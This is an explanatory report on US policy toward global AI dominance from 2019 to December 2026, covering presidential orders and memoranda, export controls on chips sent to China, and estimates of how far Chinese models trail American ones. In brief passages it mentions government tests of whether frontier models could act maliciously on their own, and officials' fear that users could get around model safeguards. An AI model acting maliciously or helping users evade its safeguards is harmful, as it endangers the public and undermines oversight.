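# The US government's goal of global AI dominance

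## What the documents say

Global dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) has been the declared aim of United States policy since 23 January 2025, three days after Donald Trump returned to office. The government wanted a lasting American lead before it used the word "dominance". Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, and Joe Biden made leading the world in AI an aim of national security policy in October 2024. Four documents contain most of the policy: a memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024, and an order, a plan and a second memorandum that Trump's White House issued between January 2025 and June 2026. These documents have more in common than the two presidents' rhetoric suggests.

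A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such models and run them for users on very large amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The leading American companies sell access to their best models, which they keep on servers they control. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that encode its abilities) anyone can download. They can then run and modify the model, and its maker cannot take it back. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or AI models to other countries. These controls can also apply inside the US, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

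The 2019 order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic leadership in AI, mostly through research, data and training. In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in the most basic ones, such as advanced chips, the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so from then on the US was trying to slow its main competitor as well as outpace it.

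### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the election that returned Trump to office. It has three objectives. The US must "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The government must use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards. It must also keep working with allies to build an international framework for governing AI.

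Biden's reasoning was largely defensive. The US had a head start, but competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend on research at a level American developers could not match without government help. He argued that losing the lead would damage national security and erode human rights and democratic norms around the world. He also argued that a leading country can work with like-minded ones to limit misuse and accidents, a reason Trump's texts do not repeat.

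Biden thought the American lead came from people and chips, and his orders follow from that. The American industry rests in substantial part on scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who moved there from abroad, so Biden made it "a national security priority" to let highly skilled noncitizens come and work, and told the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use every legal power they had to attract them. The US also had to keep designing the most sophisticated chips and building the most advanced data centres, and the office of the White House chief of staff was to speed up permits for data centre sites and the power lines, clean energy and fibre cables that serve them.

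Biden also wanted to keep American AI technology secret. He wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to take what American companies had made, and he gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to list the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign actor could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. Model weights were a particular worry, since anyone who obtains them can use a model's abilities without paying to create them.

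Much of NSM-25 deals with testing and restraint. The AI Safety Institute, an office within the Commerce Department, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The testers were to check whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop classified tests for cyber risks, and the Energy Department for nuclear risks. Biden also ordered a companion framework for the government's own use of AI in national security, with a list of forbidden uses, minimum checks on "high impact" uses, a yearly inventory and protection for whistleblowers.

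Biden also wrote that the country should judge its success "not only by the preeminence of United States technology and innovation" but also by its leadership in developing global norms and its participation in institutions rooted in international law.

### The order of January 2025 and the Action Plan

Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is less than two pages long. Its central sentence makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of the economy, the country's security and what Trump called "human flourishing". The 2019 order used the same verbs but had "leadership" instead of "dominance". The 2025 order still uses "leadership" in its title and opening section, and nothing in it distinguishes the two terms.

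Trump attributed the existing lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and said that keeping it required AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order gave two main tasks to his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security. They had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's main AI order of October 2023, which Trump had already revoked, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. NSM-25 had grown out of the same 2023 order, but Trump did not formally rescind the memorandum for another sixteen months.

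The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 under the names of three advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. They wrote on its first page that the US "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". They reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for the technology and make wide economic and military gains. The ABC News reporter Will Steakin, in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025), reported that the 24-page plan contains over 90 federal actions. The plan groups them under three "pillars".

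The innovation pillar mostly aims to remove obstacles for companies. Agencies are to find federal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when they award discretionary AI funding. The government's standards institute is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. But the plan also calls for research into the inner workings of frontier models, which, by its own account, experts understand poorly, and for a better science of testing. It also calls for support for American open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research.

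The infrastructure section of America's AI Action Plan covers data centres, chip factories and, above all, electricity. The plan says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that the "path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend". It calls for faster environmental permits, federal land for data centres and more electricians.

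Abroad, the plan calls for American firms to offer hardware, models, software, applications and standards as one package to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", so that these countries do not come to depend on rivals. It would deny adversaries all advanced compute. To that end, the White House proposed checking the location of chips, monitoring countries through which buyers divert them, and extending export controls from whole chip-making systems to their component sub-systems. Allies that sell adversaries what the US withholds could face tariffs. The same pillar contains the plan's main safety measure. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is Biden's AI Safety Institute under a new name, is to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, partly because the White House expected the dangers of American models to preview those of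 foreign ones.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25. It is narrower in scope than the Action Plan, covering the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. In it Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The word "dominance" does not appear in the memorandum, but it does appear in a heading of the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

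Trump argued for the change on grounds of speed. He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy and let the government grow dependent on single vendors, while competitors fielded autonomous military technology with little regard for human oversight. So the memorandum is largely a set of deadlines. Defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to change their buying rules to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Officials had 90 days to draw up a plan for access to compute and update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

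A provision with no counterpart in Biden's text requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The background is probably a quarrel with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

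The White House's criticism of NSM-25 in the fact sheet is only partly fair. The White House blamed Biden's memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. The memorandum does refer constantly to rights and safeguards, which readers may or may not consider ideological. But the criticism about vendors doesn't match the text, in which Biden asked for procurement rules that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive.

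### What stayed and what changed

Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead in AI, and both thought that lead depended heavily on compute. Each told officials to speed up permits for data centres and power, but Biden asked for the power to be consistent with climate goals, whereas Trump's Action Plan rejected "radical climate dogma". Both also offered to help companies guard against theft. By 2026 the concern had widened from stolen model weights to include distillation, in which a competitor cheaply copies a better model's abilities by training its own model on the better one's outputs. NSPM-11 directs the security agencies to help willing companies resist it. Both presidents also wanted soldiers and intelligence officers to use AI sooner.

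Trump's documents differ most clearly from Biden's on immigration. Biden had called it a national security priority, but none of Trump's three texts mentions it. The Action Plan's chapter on the workforce for AI infrastructure covers electricians, heating and cooling technicians and apprenticeships, and NSPM-11 relies on special pay, new hiring programmes and a reserve of outside experts. If Biden was right that much of the industry's talent came from abroad, this is a large omission from a plan for staying ahead.

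Safety testing survived in a reduced form. Biden's testers were to look at dangers to the public across a wide range, from pathogens to discrimination, with deadlines and a minimum number of models. The Action Plan keeps evaluations for cyber and weapons risks, adds a search for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and sets no deadline for either. In NSPM-11 testing mostly answers a buyer's question, namely whether a system that the government fields is reliable, secure and under control. (Under Biden, too, developers took part in pre-release tests voluntarily, so neither president was giving up or imposing a legal duty here.)

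Trump's memorandum protects the rights of a narrower group of people than Biden's policy did. Biden repeatedly invoked human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, and required agencies to follow international humanitarian and human rights law. Trump's memorandum forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and protects the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens under the Constitution. It does not use the phrase "human rights" or include a list of forbidden uses, although Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain one.

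The documents shift from treating international institutions as part of the goal to treating them as a place to compete. Biden counted new global norms as success. The Action Plan supports work with like-minded nations but complains that too many international efforts have produced burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It tells diplomats to argue for American values and against authoritarian influence. It is also the only one of the four texts that names China; the others refer to competitors and adversaries.

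The word "dominance" may matter less than it seems to. Sullivan's 2022 formula also set no upper limit, so the lead Washington wanted hardly grew. The larger change is that a big lead, which was one part of success under Biden, is nearly all of it under Trump.

### Whether any text defines dominance

None of the documents defines "dominance". Executive Order 14179 defines one term, "artificial intelligence", by pointing to an existing statute. NSPM-11 defines eleven terms, including "steerability" and "chain of command", but not "advantage" or the "overmatch" that Trump also promised. The Action Plan has no definitions section. A reasonable reading, given the Action Plan's remark about who will set global standards, is that dominance means leading every other country by enough to set terms for them.

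The documents don't make clear whether the US already has global AI dominance. In January 2025, Trump ordered the government to "sustain" it, which implies that the US already had it. Six months later, his advisers described a race to "achieve" it, and on the same page summarised the January order as a call to "retain" it. The difference matters because a country defending its dominance would probably choose different policies from one still trying to gain it.

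The documents do not define how to measure dominance. The Action Plan comes closest when it refers to the largest AI ecosystem, but it does not specify whether size means chips, models, users or revenue, and the US could lead on one of these and trail on another. The plan calls for defence and intelligence officials to assess regularly how far American, rival and adversary security agencies have adopted AI, and for the Commerce Department to evaluate the abilities of American and adversary systems. These studies could show who is ahead, but none of the documents specifies how large a lead would be enough. Biden ordered an economic assessment of the American advantage, but he did not quantify "preeminence" either.

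The Action Plan compares the contest with the space race and calls itself a "roadmap to victory", but it names no event that would show everyone the contest had been won, as the Moon landing did. The quotation from Trump at the front of the plan, about the need to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, and the word "enduring" in NSPM-11 both suggest a position that the country would have to defend indefinitely.

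### The turn towards oversight in June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, Trump left the developers of frontier models alone. That became harder in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at cybersecurity and therefore at hacking. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an order in response on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

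On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. Taking part is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Elsewhere, he presented cybersecurity as a way to enhance "our global AI dominance".

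Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and used a different power, export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The ban applied inside the US as well as abroad, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June they let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported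 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". These two aims had conflicted. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would rescind Biden's last big export rule on AI because it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security). The Action Plan also depends on foreigners buying the American stack. A technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

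Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. He cites the Anthropic case and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which was limited to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. OpenAI reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Conner is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports his argument. Trump's disclaimer is still formally accurate, because it covers only its own section of the order and doesn't affect export-control law. In practice, two of the leading American developers withdrew or held back their best models at the government's behest within a month.

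The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare, the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

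## The case for dominance and two ways to pursue it

Supporters of American dominance in AI defend the goal on economic, military and political grounds. Trump summarized the case on 13 September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins AI wins". The three arguments have separate premises, so someone could accept the military one, for example, and doubt the other two. Supporters disagree about how to achieve dominance. Some want to deny China advanced chips, while others want to sell American technology so widely that the world, perhaps including China, comes to depend on it.

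### The economic argument

The economic argument rests on the Action Plan's claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, a claim the White House repeats on its *AI Action Plan* web page. An ecosystem here means the chips, data centres, models and applications that work together, and the people who build on them. Trump's advisers don't explain how a larger ecosystem lets a country set standards, but the mechanism is familiar from older computing markets, such as PC operating systems.

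Programmers prefer to write for hardware that many customers own, and customers prefer hardware that runs plenty of software. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has benefited greatly from this. Programmers have spent almost twenty years writing software with its CUDA tools, which work only on Nvidia's chips, so a rival's chip has to be good enough to justify rewriting that software. Customers also find it expensive to switch suppliers. A health ministry that runs its hospitals on an American cloud service would have to move its data, retest its software and retrain its staff. Once enough customers depend on one supplier, newcomers have to match its formats, security rules and testing methods. The supplier's sales pay for its next generation of products, and its government can threaten to cut customers off.

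China could use the same mechanism, so the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, calls leaving foreign demand unmet "an unforced error". Vice-President JD Vance made a similar case at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He wanted American AI to be the world's "gold standard", and reminded his audience of the cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment that authoritarian states had already exported.

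The argument is more convincing for chips than for models. A company can often replace one language model with another by changing a few lines of code, and anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, so a large share of the model market may not keep customers from switching. The White House also wrote in the plan that it is "the uses of technology that create economic growth". If so, a country that is good at using AI could get much of the benefit without owning the largest ecosystem.

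### The military argument

AI can help analysts search satellite images and intercepted messages, help hackers find flaws in software, and help weapons find targets with less human guidance. The military case for dominance assumes that these gains are large enough to affect who would win a war or dare to start one, and that a rival that had them would be likely to use them against the US or its allies. Biden's officials and Trump's both accept its conclusion. Trump wrote at the front of the Action Plan that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reads the plan as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security.

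Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early, much starker version of the argument from outside government. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he predicted that AI systems could be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that systems far more capable than any human would soon follow. He thought that a lead of even a year or two at that point could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. Much of his case depends on a small lead growing by itself, which many supporters of the goal do not assume.

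The premise about usefulness looks sound, at least for hacking, since the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed Trump towards oversight in 2026. The premise about size is shakier, because having the best models doesn't automatically give a country the best-equipped forces. In a passage that AGORA reproduces, Trump's advisers blamed "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations, for holding back AI's benefits. Armies are such organisations, and one that used slightly weaker models everywhere might gain more than one that was still negotiating contracts for the strongest.

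### The political argument

Supporters also fear that a world that relied on the Chinese Communist Party's AI would be less free. They worry about what models would tell people, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Action Plan directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. Supporters also worry about surveillance, and Trump's advisers complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition. In Paris, Vance warned that working with authoritarian regimes on infrastructure meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Aschenbrenner argued that a dictator with sufficiently advanced AI would no longer need the loyalty of human soldiers and police, and so might never fall.

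Biden's officials gave a milder version of the argument when they tied the American lead to human rights and democratic norms. But a lead shared among democracies would address the same fear, which weakens the argument as a case for American dominance. The worry about censorship is also weaker for open-weight models, because other developers can retrain them. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. Retraining doesn't address the worry about surveillance, which is probably the stronger part of the case.

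### A gap or a share

People who accept all three arguments can still disagree about whether to sell China a chip, because some take dominance to mean having the most capable AI and others take it to mean having the largest market share. The Action Plan contains both meanings. The White House wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and the line about the largest ecosystem refers to market share.

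Those who would deny China compute see dominance as a gap in capability, and they want the best American models to be as many months ahead of China's as possible. Compute is the AI input China finds hardest to make for itself, so every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese developer narrows the gap, whoever profits from the sale. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, took the strictest form of this view at a hearing in December 2026, saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

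Those who favor selling chips to China measure dominance by the share of the world's AI that runs on American technology. They count a sale by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, as a loss even when its chip is worse than Nvidia's, because the money pays for Huawei's next chip and the buyer's programmers learn Huawei's software. They argue that a ban gives Huawei the whole Chinese market, from which it can expand abroad. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while withholding the best chips.

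The usual reply is that China won't stay dependent on American technology. Its government wants self-sufficiency in chips, so its companies would use American ones to catch up and drop them when they could. Chinese officials gave some evidence of this in August 2025, when they urged companies to avoid the chip that Lutnick was defending. Another problem is that dependence is useful to Washington only if it is prepared to cut customers off. Each time it does so, as with Anthropic's models in June 2026, other customers have a reason to look for alternatives.

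Both camps would sell chips to close allies, and hardly anyone in Washington openly proposes selling China the newest ones. The camps have disagreed about sales to countries in between and about selling older chips to China.

### Countries in between

Biden's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule, in January 2025, a week before he left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could in effect buy none. All other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a default allowance of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, and could get more if their governments signed security agreements with the US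 or their companies met American security standards. The largest American cloud companies could build data centers abroad more freely if they kept at least half of their computing power in the US.

Biden's officials worried that chips sold to a third country could end up in China, or that Chinese companies could rent them in the third country. They also wanted the biggest AI data centres to be in the US and allied countries. Nvidia used the market-share argument against the caps, saying they would send excluded customers to Huawei. Trump's Commerce Department agreed and announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to "second-tier status".

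Two months later, on the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* links the order to the plan's chapter on diplomacy. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme and invite groups of companies to propose full-stack packages. Each package had to include chips and data centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming, and the companies had to name their target countries. Under the plan, the Export-Import Bank and other federal agencies would help arrange deals that met American security requirements. Trump was offering to help these countries buy chips that Biden had rationed, although he too attached security conditions.

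### Older chips for China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American limits on sales to China. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Opponents of the sales pointed out that the H20 was weak at training models but its fast memory made it good at running them, and that running models was taking up a growing share of the world's compute.

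Allowing sales of the H200 was a much bigger concession, because the chip has more than six times the H20's processing power. Trump announced in December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US. In January 2026 the Commerce Department put this into a rule covering the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports. Officials would now judge export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Among other conditions, a seller could ship to China no more than half the volume it sold in the US.

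The H200 policy was an attempt to achieve both kinds of dominance. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, stayed off limits to preserve the gap, while sales of the older H200 were supposed to win the market. But buyers can make up for older chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity, so the gap depends on the number of chips as well as their quality.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the quantities public on 19 November 2026 by releasing the licence records. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists some of the buyers: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker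 BYD. The Pentagon has linked all four to the Chinese military. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) adds that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible fronts for smuggling.

Nvidia sold China far fewer H200-family chips than the US government approved. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler doesn't seem to have been reluctant to allow sales, since three people told The Information that he had pressed his staff to approve them faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in its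 third quarter and stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. Sales on that scale can hardly have made China dependent on American chips.

### The position in December 2026

The balance moved towards denial in November 2026, partly because of a scandal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but Nvidia reinstated him within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Lutnick's department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed.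 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it".

In the middle of the month the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access, the rental of restricted chips over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and certain other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because of the risk of diversion. The rule partly returns to the thinking behind the diffusion rule, but it lists five risky countries instead of capping more than a hundred. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),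 the department still promises to promote "the global adoption of American technology". It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that Lutnick's department had lost some control of the policy.

Bessent said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were now in place. Many in Congress disagree. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". On 3 December Scott endorsed adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms:

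- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

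The bills have support from both parties, including from Elizabeth Warren, a prominent Senate Democrat. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers first put them into the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia's position has softened. It lobbied successfully against a similar measure in 2025, but at the December hearing Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act, remarked that Huang now said he supported it. Huang also conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

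As of 4 December, the defence bill had not passed. Even if it passed, selling the H200 to China would remain legal case by case unless Congress objected within the 30 days allowed.

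## Whether a lead can last

Selling advanced chips to China does the US little harm if China would catch up anyway, but a great deal if a lead of a few months can become permanent. By most measurements, the American lead in 2026 was between two and ten months, depending on the test and the week it was measured. People disagree much more about how a lead of that size changes over time.

### How large the lead is

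The simplest way to measure a lag is to take a follower's best model and look up when the leader first had one as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

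A lag measured like this grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored higher on another Artificial Analysis index than every rival except Claude Opus 5.5 when Moonshot first sold access to it, twelve days earlier. Averages are more informative than the lag on a single day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. Its figure in October 2025 was three months.

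Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers are behind, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier on a mixture of public and unpublished tests. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, but its estimate is close to the post's figure for secret benchmarks.

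Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reported the smallest gap, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The scores came from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That gap is about 40 points on Arena's scale, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many models answer everyday questions well, so these votes are a weak test of the abilities that matter in research or war.

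Hacking is a better test of those. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

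Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough proxy for comparing China with the US. Some Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, keep their main models closed, so the figures may overstate China's lag. But leaving out unreleased models, as every outside index does, probably understates the lag by more. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Chinese developers must have unreleased models too, but they have less compute to build them with.

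### How followers catch up

A follower can learn much of what it needs from published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Developers that release their models' weights share even more, with American companies as well as Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

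Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed way for a follower to catch up. It spares the follower much of the expensive trial and error that produced the stronger model. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Analysts told Fortune that distillation was not the only explanation for Chinese laboratories' progress, because they had also learned to do more with less compute.

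In internal discussions in October 2026, DeepSeek researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if Chinese companies lost all access to American outputs for distillation. The Information reported the estimate, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun policing distillation much harder in September, and Chinese researchers said that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and gave worse answers to suspicious accounts. The nine-month figure is a guess by people with an interest in the answer, but it suggests that distillation accounts for a sizeable part of China's position and that China would remain competitive without it.

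Theft and the movement of people are harder to measure. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese start-ups. Researchers who return to China take knowledge with them legally. But a 2025 Hoover Institution study of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work, so tighter American visa rules would not deprive China of most of them.

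*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, LessWrong, 2026) separates abilities that China derives from the US, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes, from those it develops with its own chips, talent and data. If most of China's progress comes from the US, China can follow closely but would struggle to overtake it, and would slow down if the US did.

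A leader can lengthen its lead by publishing less, guarding its weights and keeping its best models for its own research. It also earns more, because people pay for the most capable model when a task is too hard for cheaper ones. The best closed models keep making new tasks possible, which, according to the newsletter Interconnects, leaves open models permanently catching up. The leader can spend the extra revenue on compute, where the gap between the countries is much wider than in models.

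### The gap in compute

No government publishes a count of AI chips, so researchers estimate it indirectly. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a building roughly indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, and three appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside.

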